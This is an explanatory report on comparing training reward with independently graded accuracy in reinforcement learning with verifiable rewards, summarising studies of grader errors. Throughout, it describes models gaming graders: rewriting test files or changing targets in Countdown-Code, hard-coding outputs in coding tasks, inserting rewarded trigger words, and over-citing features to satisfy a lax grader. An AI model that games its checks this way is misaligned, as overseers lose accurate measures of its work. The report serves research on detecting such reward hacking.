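# Comparing training reward with independently graded held-out accuracy in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

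## What are the two curves, and what is each meant to measure?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check, mainly in mathematics and coding. The model writes a response, the program accepts or rejects it, and the result becomes the reward that training tries to increase. The first curve plots the average of this reward, called the training reward, against the number of training steps. The second curve plots accuracy, measured either on problems kept out of training or by a stricter grader whose results are never used in the reward.

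The first curve, training reward, should rise because training optimizes it. The rise could come from the model solving more problems or from it writing more responses that pass the check without solving the problem, since both earn the same reward.

### One training step

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports the settings used to train a model called R1-Zero. At each training step, the current model writes 16 responses, called rollouts, to each of 32 problems, for a total of 512. It samples them at a temperature of 1, which means that it draws each next token (a word or piece of a word) according to its unaltered probabilities. The training grader then marks the responses. On a math problem, the model has to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, and a program compares it with a reference answer and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. On a coding problem,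 the grader runs the model's code against test cases.

Next comes a comparison inside each group of 16. The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), turns each reward $r_i$ into an advantage, which is the response's score relative to the other responses to the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the group size and std is the standard deviation. Suppose the grader accepts 4 of the 16 responses. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected one gets −0.58. If the grader accepts only one of the 16, that response gets +3.87. If it accepts all or none, the rewards are all equal and the group contributes no learning signal.

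The large value for a lone success comes from dividing by the standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this division gives more weight to problems where most responses got the same verdict. Among later variants, Dr. GRPO drops the division and DAPO discards groups with identical rewards, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of grading errors in RLVR.

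Finally the update changes the model's weights so as to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(w_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(w_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{KL}\Big)$$

averaged over problems. The ratio $w_i$ is the new model's probability of writing response $i$ divided by the old model's. Responses with a positive advantage become more probable and the rest less probable. The clip limits how much the objective can gain from moving that ratio in one go, and the last term penalizes drift from a reference model, with drift measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' output probabilities. Then the next step starts with fresh problems and the slightly changed model. R1-Zero went through 10,400 of these.

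### A math answer and a short program

If the reference answer is 1/3 and one of the 16 responses ends in 12/36, a grader that only compares strings of characters rejects it. Rejecting a correct answer in this way is called a false negative. The response gets −0.58, the same as if it had ended in 5/7, and the update makes the whole solution less probable, including its sound reasoning.

The fraction example comes from *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026), which audits four widely used configurations of math graders. Xin rewrote reference answers without changing their mathematical meaning, and the configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Many failures came from trivial formatting differences. For one configuration, whitespace and punctuation, such as a period after the answer, caused 93.0% of the failures. Models do not produce such rewrites at the rates Xin did,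 so these figures are not error rates for any actual training run, but they do show that whether an answer is marked correct depends on the grader. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) gives other cases that rule-based graders handle badly, including answers with units, such as "3 hours".

The opposite mistake is an accepted error, or false positive, in which a wrong response earns the reward. One of Xin's four graders allows a relative difference of one part in ten thousand between the answer and the reference, so it accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000. It accepted every off-by-one answer it judged for references of 10,000 or more, and none for smaller references. A model that miscounts by one on such a problem receives the same positive advantage as a model that counts correctly.

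In an exercise from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the model receives some numbers and a target, and must combine the numbers with ordinary arithmetic, using each once, to reach the target. For example, given 2, 3 and 7 and a target of 13, the model could answer 2 × 3 + 7. The task comes as two Python files, one containing the problem with a blank for the expression and the other containing the test. The training grader runs the test file and gives a reward of 1 if it returns True.

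But the model can write to both files. It can fill in the blank, change the target to 12 and submit 2 + 3 + 7, or rewrite the test so that it always returns True. All three earn the reward, but only the first solves the problem. Khalifa and colleagues therefore compute a second, true reward, which they never train on, by checking the submitted expression against the original numbers and target. They define reward hacking as a response that earns the first reward but fails the second. An ordinary program can also be an accepted error without any tampering, if it passes the available tests but fails on untested inputs.

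### What the training reward adds up

Both kinds of mistake fit into some short bookkeeping. Treat each quantity as a fraction of all the responses sampled:

training reward = correct responses accepted + accepted errors

true accuracy = correct responses accepted + rejected correct answers

The first line comes from Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. They assume a grader that never rejects a correct response, which is convenient for their mathematics, and under that assumption accuracy is simply the reward multiplied by (1 − q), where q is the accepted-error share, the fraction of accepted responses that are wrong. Real graders do reject correct answers, so the second line has to put them back. Subtracting one line from the other gives

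training reward − true accuracy = accepted errors − rejected correct answers

Suppose a grader scores 100 responses. It accepts 50 correct ones and 10 wrong ones, and rejects 5 correct ones and 35 wrong ones. The training reward is 0.60, the true accuracy is 0.55, and q, the share of accepted responses that are wrong, is 10/60, or about 17%. If the grader instead rejects 10 correct responses and 30 wrong ones, the true accuracy is 0.60, the same as the reward, even though the grader misjudged 20 of the 100 responses.

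So two curves that coincide are weaker evidence of a sound grader than they seem. The reward can also sit below true accuracy, which is quite plausible in mathematics because rule-based graders there err mostly by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements in which at least 99% of the answers such graders accepted were correct, but the graders accepted on average only 86% to 93% of correct answers. If a grader mishandles final periods, a model that learns to omit them gains reward without getting more mathematics right, and this would not be considered hacking.

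The reward in a training log is often not the fraction of responses accepted. *DeepSeek-R1* adds a reward for proper formatting to the reward for a correct answer, with equal weight. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) gives 10 points for a correct response and subtracts 10 if the response reaches the length limit before it ends. Anyone comparing a reward curve with an accuracy curve has to undo these adjustments first, or the difference between the curves is meaningless.

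### Three differences, two gaps

The held-out accuracy curve can differ from the training reward curve in the problems used, the grader, and how the model samples responses, often in more than one of these at once.

The accuracy curve in *DeepSeek-R1*, for example, tracks scores on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. The training problems are different. DeepSeek took its math training problems from contests held before 2023 and removed any text that shared a ten-word sequence with a test question, though it acknowledges that this filter misses paraphrases. In training, the model wrote 16 responses per problem at temperature 1. For the AIME score, it wrote 64 at temperature 0.6, which favors more probable tokens, and sampled only from the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. The reported score, pass@1,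 is the fraction of those responses that are correct. The change in sampling settings can raise or lower a model's accuracy even if the model has learned nothing between the two measurements.

In Countdown-Code, the two curves differ mainly in the grader. Two checks score the same response, so any disagreement between them can't be due to the choice of problem or chance in sampling. Khalifa and colleagues also set aside 1,000 problems for validation, separate from the 4,000 they trained on, which allows a comparison between training and held-out problems.

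In this report, the grader gap is the training grader's score minus the independent grader's score on the same responses. If the independent grader made no mistakes, this gap would equal the training grader's accepted errors minus its rejected correct answers. A large grader gap suggests a problem with the training grader. The generalization gap is accuracy on training problems minus accuracy on held-out problems, with the same grader marking both. When it is large, the model has probably learned things about its training problems that don't carry over to others. Subtracting an AIME score from a training reward combines both gaps with the difference in sampling, and separating them requires further measurements.

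The definition of "correct" is also a choice. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the aim is valid reasoning, a right answer reached through faulty steps is an accepted error. An independent grader that reads only final answers cannot detect such errors.

### Where the comparison comes from

This kind of plot predates RLVR. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to study reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward comes from a reward model, a neural network trained to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. They wanted to know how real quality changes as training raises the predicted score. Collecting enough human judgments to measure real quality throughout training would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans and called its score the gold reward. They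 used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on such labels. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and plotted both the proxy and gold scores.

The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed at first and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the starting one, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

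$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where α and β are constants fitted to each setup. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and past that point more training makes the responses worse by the gold standard. For the simpler method of sampling $n$ responses and keeping the one with the best proxy score, the curve was $d(\alpha - \beta d)$. Gao and colleagues settled on that formula from data up to $n$ = 1,000 and then confirmed it at up to 60,000, which is a fairly demanding test. They read the distance between proxy and gold as the extent to which the model exploits the proxy. The gold reward was gold only by stipulation, of course, as it was one more neural network. The rise and fall does not seem peculiar to their setup, though: *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later work found the same inverted U in methods that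 train on preferences directly, with no reward model.

Lambert and colleagues named RLVR in 2024. It replaces the reward model with a verification function. They plotted reward on the training problems alongside scores on the corresponding tests for grade-school math, competition math and instructions with checkable constraints. Reward rose in all three, and test scores ended above the starting model's. The average score over all their benchmarks did not always rise, and it tended to drop when they let the model drift far from its starting point. They used the test-score curves to choose which checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, to release, and for every model size they chose one from before the end of the run. Choosing a checkpoint by its test scores makes those scores a less independent measure, which is presumably why they also kept a separate set of evaluations whose scores they did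 not look at during development.

*DeepSeek-R1* made the accuracy curve famous, with R1-Zero's AIME score rising from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The paper shows that curve beside a plot of response length rather than training reward, so it is strong evidence that the model improved, but readers can learn little from it about how well the reward tracked the improvement.

### Why automatic checks looked safer

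DeepSeek-AI kept neural reward models away from its reasoning problems on purpose. The company had observed that models learn to exploit them in large-scale training, and retraining them costs computing power. Its own paper has an example from a run that did use one, a reward model for helpfulness: the reward went up while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, went down. (A helpfulness score and a contest score measure different things, so this is not a grader gap in the strict sense.)

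Answer matchers are used instead of reward models because they are harder to exploit. A reward model scores any text, including text unlike its training data, and training reinforces whatever scores well. An answer matcher rewards only a matching answer, and there are few ways to reach the numerical answer to a hard problem without solving it. Khalifa and colleagues, who study reward hacking, acknowledge that in mathematics passing the check is nearly the same as achieving the real goal. Gupta and Joshi describe an earlier survey that goes further, presenting RLVR as effectively eliminating reward hacking on the grounds that a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker.

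A reward computed by fixed code, with no neural network to fool, can still be a poor measure of the intended task. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the reward was the score in a boat-racing game, which gave points for hitting targets along the route rather than for winning the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets as they reappeared, and it averaged 20% more points than human players without finishing the course. An answer matcher for contest problems is a much better measure of its task, but a test suite covers only the inputs its writer thought of, and a test file that the model can edit is barely a check at all. GRPO works the same way with all three graders and, as Gupta and Joshi observe, amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including errors.

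## When can training reward rise while correctness falls?

If the grader rejects no correct responses, accuracy is $p(1-q)$, where $p$ is the fraction of responses it accepts and $q$ is the fraction of accepted responses that are wrong. Training increases $p$ but does not directly optimize $q$. Moya and colleagues worked out when $q$ grows fast enough to lower accuracy while the reward keeps rising.

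Suppose that over part of a run, the share of responses the verifier accepts, $p$, rises from 0.50 to 0.70, and the share of accepted responses that are wrong, $q$, rises from 0.10 to 0.40. Training reward rises by 20 percentage points, but accuracy falls from 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45 to 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42. Accepted errors increase from 5 to 28 per 100 responses.

Accuracy can rise even as $q$ grows. If $q$ had stopped at 0.30, accuracy would have been 0.49, an improvement even though the share of errors among accepted responses had tripled. In this example, accuracy falls only if $q$ exceeds about 0.36.

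### The condition for falling accuracy

With a dot for the rate of change during training, the product rule gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,p(1-q) = (1-q)\,\dot p - p\,\dot q$$

so accuracy falls whenever $p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$. The left side is the accuracy lost as accepted responses shift toward errors, and the right side is the accuracy gained from having more responses accepted. In the example, with the average of the starting and final values standing in for $p$ and $q$, the loss is 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18 and the gain is 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.15. The difference is the drop of three points.

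In Proposition 3.1, Moya and colleagues make the idealized assumption that training always moves the model's weights along the exact gradient of the reward, the direction in which expected reward rises fastest. Under that assumption, some later model in a run has higher reward and lower accuracy than an earlier one if and only if the inequality holds at some moment. Reward grows at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, which is never negative. If accuracy is falling, the weights must be moving, so the gradient is not zero and the reward must be rising at that same moment.

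### Two forces on the accepted-error share

Whether $q$ grows depends on how the model's weights tie different kinds of responses together. Sort the responses into correct ones, accepted errors and rejected ones, and let $s_C$, $s_E$ and $s_R$ be the gradients of each group's log-probability. Each is an arrow in the space of weights, pointing in the direction that makes its group more probable. Moya and colleagues show that

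$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{q}{1-q} = p(1-p)\Big[(s_E - s_C)\cdot(s_C - s_R) + q\,\lVert s_E - s_C\rVert^2\Big]$$

and $q$ grows exactly when the bracket is positive (Proposition 3.2).

They call the term containing $q$ hack bias. The reward gradient averages over everything the grader accepts, so accepted errors pull on it in proportion to their share. This pull is never negative, and it grows with $q$ if the arrows stay fixed. The model generates its own training data, so a feedback loop is possible in which more accepted errors at one step strengthen the push toward them at the next.

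The other term, correctness-to-hack leakage, measures whether the features that distinguish correct responses from rejected ones are even more pronounced in accepted errors. Suppose the rejected programs in a coding run are usually long and unfinished, the correct ones are shorter, and programs that hard-code the expected test outputs are shorter still. An update that favors shorter programs then favors the hard-coded ones most, and leakage is positive. If the hard-coded programs instead resembled the rejected ones, leakage would be negative, and learning to solve the problems would discourage hard-coding.

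Moya and colleagues tested the formula on contextual bandits, simple learning problems in which each choice stands alone. They used eight prompts, each with 16 correct responses, 16 accepted errors and 16 rejected responses, and described every response by four numbers. Training adjusted only four weights, so they could compute every gradient exactly. In every run, the grader initially accepted two thirds of responses. Leakage started at −1 and hack bias at 4$q$, so $q$ should initially grow only if it starts above 0.25.

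- With $q$ starting at 0.1, reward and accuracy both improved.
- With $q$ starting at 0.3, accuracy improved for a while and then declined as reward went on rising.
- With $q$ starting at 0.5, accuracy fell throughout the recorded part of the run.

In the middle run, $q$ grows from the outset but does no visible damage at first, because the initial loss term $p\,\dot q$ is only about 0.006 under the settings used, while the gain term $(1-q)\,\dot p$ is about 0.035. In the run that started at 0.5, the initial loss is already larger than the gain, at about 0.037 against 0.031.

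A further experiment held $p$ and $q$ at the same starting values ($q$ at 0.3) and changed only the features of the rejected responses. Accuracy began to fall early with leakage at +1 and fell later at −1. At −3, reward and accuracy rose together throughout. Accuracy can therefore rise in one model and fall in another with the same reward and accepted-error share, because of differences in the responses the grader rejected. The bandits are tiny, but Moya and colleagues also saw reward rise and accuracy fall in a small language model.

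### Why the training log cannot settle the matter

Moya and colleagues prove that, without further information about correctness, nobody can tell from a training log whether accepted errors exist (Proposition 4.1). This is true even if the log contains every problem, response and verdict, along with the model's weights and gradients at every step.

The proof compares two hypothetical runs with the same starting model, problems, grader and random numbers. Every response the grader accepts is correct in run A, but some of those same responses are wrong in run B. Because the models start out identical, they write the same responses at step one, get the same verdicts and receive the same updates. The same is true at every later step, so the two training logs are identical. Any alarm computed from the log must therefore go off in both runs or in neither, so it is wrong about one of them. Adding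 randomness to the alarm doesn't help, because its chance of catching the errors in run B would equal its chance of a false alarm in run A.

Even if we know that some accepted responses are wrong, we cannot tell which ones from the log alone. If every accepted response labeled correct were relabeled wrong, and vice versa, the log would stay the same. A method that judges a particular response using only the log must therefore be wrong at least half the time under one of the two labelings (Proposition 4.2).

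The same swap rules out correcting training automatically from the log, since an update that makes accepted errors rarer under one labeling makes correct responses rarer under the other (Proposition 4.3). This applies to the penalty for drifting from a reference model. Moya and colleagues show that the penalty limits how much the probability of accepted errors can change but does not control whether it rises or falls. Their correction relies on audits that supply correctness labels.

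The analysis of how $q$ grows assumes a fixed grader, exact gradients and infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates gradients from a sample of responses and takes steps of finite size. In the bandit runs, finite steps changed the measured quantities by only about 0.01 at the largest learning rate tested, but these runs still used exact gradients.

The analysis also assumes that the grader never rejects a correct answer. If it does reject some, accuracy can fall simply because those answers become rarer. The argument about the log is more robust. It does not use exact gradients, and Moya and colleagues point out that allowing rejected correct answers only increases the number of labelings that cannot be told apart using the log.

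People do catch reward hacking by reading responses. In Countdown-Code, where the model can edit the problem file, anyone who sees it change the target from 13 to 12 knows that it has cheated. The reader relies on both the logged response and an understanding of what the task was for. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge of the task can rule out some labelings, in which case their impossibility proof may no longer apply.

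On this reading, it is almost a matter of logic that checking a grader requires information about correctness that its verdicts do not contain. The result does rule out guaranteeing detection with a better statistic or more detailed logging. A sudden jump in reward may well be suspicious, but only to someone who already has some idea of how quickly models learn the task.

### Random grading errors

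The analysis so far shows how accepted errors can take over, without showing which faults in a grader lead there. Purely random mistakes turn out to be fairly harmless. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modeled a grader that accepts correct responses with one fixed probability, the true positive rate (TPR), and wrong responses with another, the false positive rate (FPR). The difference is Youden's index:

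$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

On average a correct response earns $J$ more reward than a wrong one. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation σ, so the average gap in advantage is $J/\sigma$. In the simplest version of the model, with $b$ for the probability of a wrong response and η for the learning rate, this leads to

$$\dot b = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,b^2(1-b)^2$$

If $J$ is positive, training eventually eliminates wrong responses. If it is zero, their share stays the same on average, and if it is negative, they eventually replace the correct ones. The size of $J$ affects only the speed, which Rad and colleagues summarize as "rate, not fate". A grader that accepts 90% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones has a $J$ of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so training with it should eventually reach the same accuracy as training with a perfect grader.

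Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on about 10,000 Python problems while randomly flipping the verdicts of a test suite that they treated as the truth. Accuracy on held-out problems began at about 13%. After 1,410 steps it was 20.8% with no flips, 18.6% with a $J$ of 0.7, 13.4% with a $J$ of 0, and 0.16% with a $J$ of −0.1. The change at a $J$ of zero fits the theory well. As they acknowledge, the runs were too short to show the noisier ones catching up, so the claim that noise leaves the final result unchanged rests mainly on the mathematics.

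The kind of grading error also affected accuracy. With $J$ at 0.3, accuracy reached 16.0% when the grader's only mistake was to reject correct programs and 14.6% when its only mistake was to accept wrong ones. The formula can explain this difference. When most programs are wrong, a grader that accepts many of them produces rewards with a larger σ, and dividing by σ weakens the signal. At the starting accuracy, the formula predicts a pull toward correct programs about 2.3 times as strong when the only errors are false rejections. The theory predicts the opposite order late in training, but no run got that far.

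Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found similar tolerance. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems. In their main experiment, they inverted every test result for some groups of responses to the same problem. Average reward on 90 validation problems, graded by the real tests, was 0.890 without noise. It stayed within one percentage point of that with up to 20% of groups inverted and within about two points at 30%, but dropped substantially at 40% and above. The uncertainty is considerable because there were so few problems and only three to six runs per setting. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

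Inverting all the rewards in a group reverses the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens with probability $\varepsilon$, the average advantage is $(1-2\varepsilon)$ times the clean one, so at 20% noise the updates still point in the right direction on average, with 60% of their strength. Errors in individual rewards scramble the ranking within the group and appeared to do more damage. At 10% noise, the best validation score averaged 0.891 when Plesner and colleagues inverted whole groups and 0.864 when they inverted single responses, though the 0.864 average comes from only two runs.

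They redrew the errors each time a problem came up, so the model had no consistent error to exploit, and they say these experiments do not represent a grader with persistent errors. They also tried a more realistic grader, a language model that predicted whether each program would pass its tests. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the validation score peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores that judge gave kept rising. Both judges recognized more than 90% of correct programs, but the smaller one accepted more incorrect ones. They ran each judge only once and compared its scores on training problems with real test results on validation problems, so the divergence reflects both the judge's errors and the model's different performance on training and validation problems.

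### Errors that a model can learn

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied persistent grading errors directly. They call an error systematic if it depends on the content of the response, so that a model can learn to trigger or avoid it. Their task was decimal arithmetic, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can always grade correctly. They added one flaw at a time to this perfect grader and trained two models for 500 steps. The table gives percent accuracy on 500 new problems.

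| Training grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No flaw | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common math-formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
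| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Graders that systematically rejected correct answers mostly just delayed learning, because the model could change its style to avoid rejection. In an extreme case, Egashira and colleagues used a grader that rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo got past the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. But if a grader rejects every answer to some type of problem, a model can learn nothing from those problems, however it writes.

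Systematically accepting wrong answers did lasting harm. When near misses earned full reward, the grader was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. The training reward was then close to its maximum, and learning stalled because rewards within each group were equal. The reward overstated progress, but accuracy was still much higher than at the start of training, unlike in the "python" runs, where correctness fell.

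Both trigger words earn a reward regardless of the answer, but they led to very different results. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word before mostly sound arithmetic. Models rewarded for "python" began writing imitation Python code followed by a made-up output, and they lost the ability they had started with. Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to the behavior that accompanies each word. They measure it with conditional advantage, which is the average advantage of the responses that contain the trigger, computed from the true verdicts. A positive value means that the trigger tends to accompany correct answers.

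Fifty-one further runs tested this explanation, each rewarding a different short phrase. Rewarding a phrase that was already common and associated with wrong answers tended to cause collapse. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of initial responses and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. A model rewarded for it ended up repeating the prompt, and its accuracy fell to 2%. "Let me verify" had nearly the same conditional advantage, −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9% of initial responses. The phrase never became common, and that model reached 89% accuracy.

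An error rate measured before training can therefore mislead. An instruction-tuned model in the same study never wrote the word "python" during training, so the flaw that ruined the other two models did not affect it. In another test, Egashira and colleagues used a grader that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. At the start, it accepted fewer wrong answers than the two-sided version, but training with it went worse, presumably because it pushed the model toward answers that were consistently too high or too low.

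Youden's index does not predict the result here either. The "python" grader accepts every correct answer, so its TPR is 1 and its $J$ can never be negative. Under the theory of Rad and colleagues, accuracy should then at worst stay flat, but in Qwen it fell from about 20% to under 1%. The prediction failed because the theory assumes that every wrong response to a problem has the same chance of acceptance, whereas this grader accepts one learnable kind of wrong response every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that naturally weak test suites have a positive $J$ and that accepted errors did not multiply under them, so a persistent flaw does not always lead to collapse, though a positive $J$ does not guarantee that accuracy will hold.

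The flaw did less harm when it applied less consistently. When the "python" rule applied only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the rule and learned almost normally.

### Grading explanations against an exact standard

Arithmetic has simple right answers, and the flaws in these experiments were artificial. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which the grader has to judge reasons, but the true reward can still be computed exactly. The task involves authorization policies, which are programs that allow or block an action, such as an AI agent's attempt to use a tool. Each decision depends on ten features of the situation, including the tool, the user's role and any earlier violations. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can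 compute which ones actually determine each decision.

The model had to explain a decision by citing the features responsible. The true reward combined precision, the share of the cited features that mattered, with recall, the share of a minimal sufficient reason that the explanation covered. A minimal sufficient reason is a set of features that determines the decision regardless of the other features' values, and that would no longer do so if any feature were removed. Excessive length and stating the wrong decision lowered the reward.

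Arunkumar and colleagues then built seven kinds of degraded grader, each modeled on a shortcut that developers take, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each for 150 steps. The exact grader scored every response but affected training only in the control runs. The true reward started at 0.731 on 96 examples from policies kept out of training. The table shows its final value, with two figures where they did two runs.

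| Training grader | Its flaw | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact (control) | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores irrelevant features in the explanation | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | Gives credit for relevant features, with no penalty for others | 0.692 |
| Outcome-only | Checks the decision and ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| Noise, 5% | Randomly misreads which features the model cited | 0.821 |
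| Noise, 15% | Same | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% | Same | 0.641 |
| Outdated policy | Lacks one of the policy's rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language-model judge | Uses a language model to identify the cited features | 0.865 |

The clearest reward hacking came from the sufficiency grader, which checks only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision. Citing nearly every feature always satisfies it. In the first run, the model's score from this grader ended at 0.940, while its true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Late in training, a typical explanation cited eight features when three determined the decision. The recall-only grader has the same weakness, and its score reached 0.974 while the true reward was 0.692.

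The outcome-only grader gave the model little to learn from, because almost every response stated the right decision and got full marks. In 137 of 150 steps, the model learned nothing. Its true reward went from 0.731 to 0.714, a change within the margin of error, so this run shows a perfect training reward with no improvement in true reward and no clear decline.

Noise weakened the signal, and at a 15% noise rate the true reward ended below its starting point. Plesner and colleagues measured the noise rate differently, so this result need not contradict the tolerance they found. Here the noise applied to each of the ten features separately, so a 15% rate disturbed about 80% of the scores.

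In the remaining cases the flaw did little or no harm. The size of the gap between a grader's scores and the true reward is a poor guide to the damage. By the end of training, the outdated-policy grader's scores were more than 0.3 below the true reward, a larger gap than the sufficiency grader's final 0.273, but the model still did as well as the controls. GRPO compares responses to the same problem with one another, so a grader that scores them all too low but ranks them correctly still reinforces the better ones.

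Arunkumar and colleagues propose measuring a grader's ranking mistakes before training. They write test explanations of known quality and record how often the grader scores the worse of two explanations higher, counting a tie as half a mistake. This rate, which they call selection error, was 0.504 for the outcome-only grader (no better than chance), 0.208 for the sufficiency grader and 0.030 for one of the coarse-category graders. They also record whether the grader's scores are too high or too low on average.

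In the original runs, the damage was roughly proportional to selection error times the fraction of steps that carried any signal. For the same amount of misranking, generous graders did 2.3 times as much damage as harsh ones. Arunkumar and colleagues fitted this rule after seeing the results, and it predicted only about half of the damage in the outcome-only run.

They then repeated the work with different software, a second model family and several other changes. All ten new runs with the sufficiency grader did worse than comparable runs with the exact reward, seven of them by more than two standard errors. The four outcomes appeared again in both sets of runs that included every grader, and generous graders again did more damage. But the damage was smaller, between 0.017 and 0.096 compared with 0.218 in the original runs, and none of the explanations they tested in advance, such as the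 numerical precision of the weights, accounted for the difference. Giving one model more preliminary training increased the damage from almost nothing to 0.087, which suggests that a model needs some competence before it can exploit the flaw.

In these comparisons, damage means how far a model falls short of one trained with the exact reward. A damaged model can still be better than it was before training, so the replications are stronger evidence that a generous grader reduces the gains from training than that it makes a model worse. The models were also small, with at most 4 billion parameters.

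In a final test, models trained on the artificial policies explained decisions made by real, publicly available ones. The model trained with the sufficiency grader still cited nearly every feature, and its precision tied for the lowest of the models compared. It nevertheless got the highest combined score for precision and recall, 0.779 against 0.728 for the base model, because citing almost everything raises the score on those policies. The scoring was exact and played no part in the model's reward, but anyone who looked only at the combined score would have picked the reward-hacking model as the best.

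## How can answers and programs be graded independently of the reward?

A second grader is useful to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the reward grader. If both accept the same wrong responses, training reward and measured held-out accuracy can rise together while true accuracy falls. Developers have seven main ways to grade responses a second time, and all of them make some of the same mistakes as the reward grader.

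| Method | Errors it can catch | Errors it may share with the training grader | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out problems, same grader | Answers memorized from training problems | All of the grader's mistakes | Problems absent from training |
| Hidden tests | Code fitted to the visible tests | Mistakes that neither set of tests covers | Tests the model cannot read |
| Enlarged test suite | Mistakes on inputs the first suite omits | Mistakes that nobody anticipated | A correct solution to check the new tests against |
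| Sealed execution | Edited tests, leaked answers, forged results | All weaknesses of the tests themselves | A separate account or machine for grading |
| Comparison with a reference solution | Behavior that differs from a known fix | Mistakes on inputs that nobody tried | A trusted solution, and a way to recognize harmless differences |
| Judging model or panel | Hard-coded answers, visible tricks, faulty reasoning | Anything that fools both graders | A capable model, and a check on its verdicts |
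| Altered problem | Answers tied to details of the original | Wrong methods that survive the alteration | A change whose effect on the right answer is known |

### New problems under the old grader

Testing on held-out problems with the same grader exposes a generalization gap but reveals very little about the grader's errors, because a habit that the grader wrongly rewards on one problem will usually be rewarded on others. For example, Egashira and colleagues rigged a grader to accept the word "python", and it would presumably have accepted nearly everything the models trained with it wrote on new problems too.

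Even when the answer check is sound, a higher score may not reflect better reasoning. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* describes training on two puzzles, each with a single best solution: scheduling activities and finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. Evaluation scores improved, but often because training reinforced superficial heuristics rather than new ways of reasoning.

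### Hidden tests and larger suites

In coding, developers can keep the same problem but hide some of its tests, which catches programs written around the visible ones. In an example from *The Verification Horizon* (2026) involving Carbon, a date library, a coding agent noticed that the visible tests set a particular configuration, and it built its logic around that. Hidden tests with other settings could show whether the code works more generally.

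In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) examined how well hidden tests identify cheating. They gave three coding agents 154 hard contest problems, hiding 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and leaving the rest in a folder where the agent could read and edit them. Across the three agents, 14 solutions passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. Seven were reward hacks, such as hard-coded answers. Three were heuristics that worked on only some inputs, and four were honest attempts, of which three were too slow and one missed an edge case.

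Five of the seven hacks came from nine problems with defective tests, such as tests that accepted only one of several valid outputs. The other 145 problems produced four honest failures and two hacks. Hidden tests also missed some bad solutions. Three heuristics written by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passed every test because the hidden tests were a random sample from the same suite as the visible ones and had the same gaps.

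A program that fails a sound hidden test is wrong, which is enough to plot an accuracy curve, but the failure doesn't show that the model cheated. Khalifa and colleagues make the same point about their coding experiments. They count a solution as a hack only if a monitoring model finds values copied from the visible tests or a hard-coded result designed to pass them.

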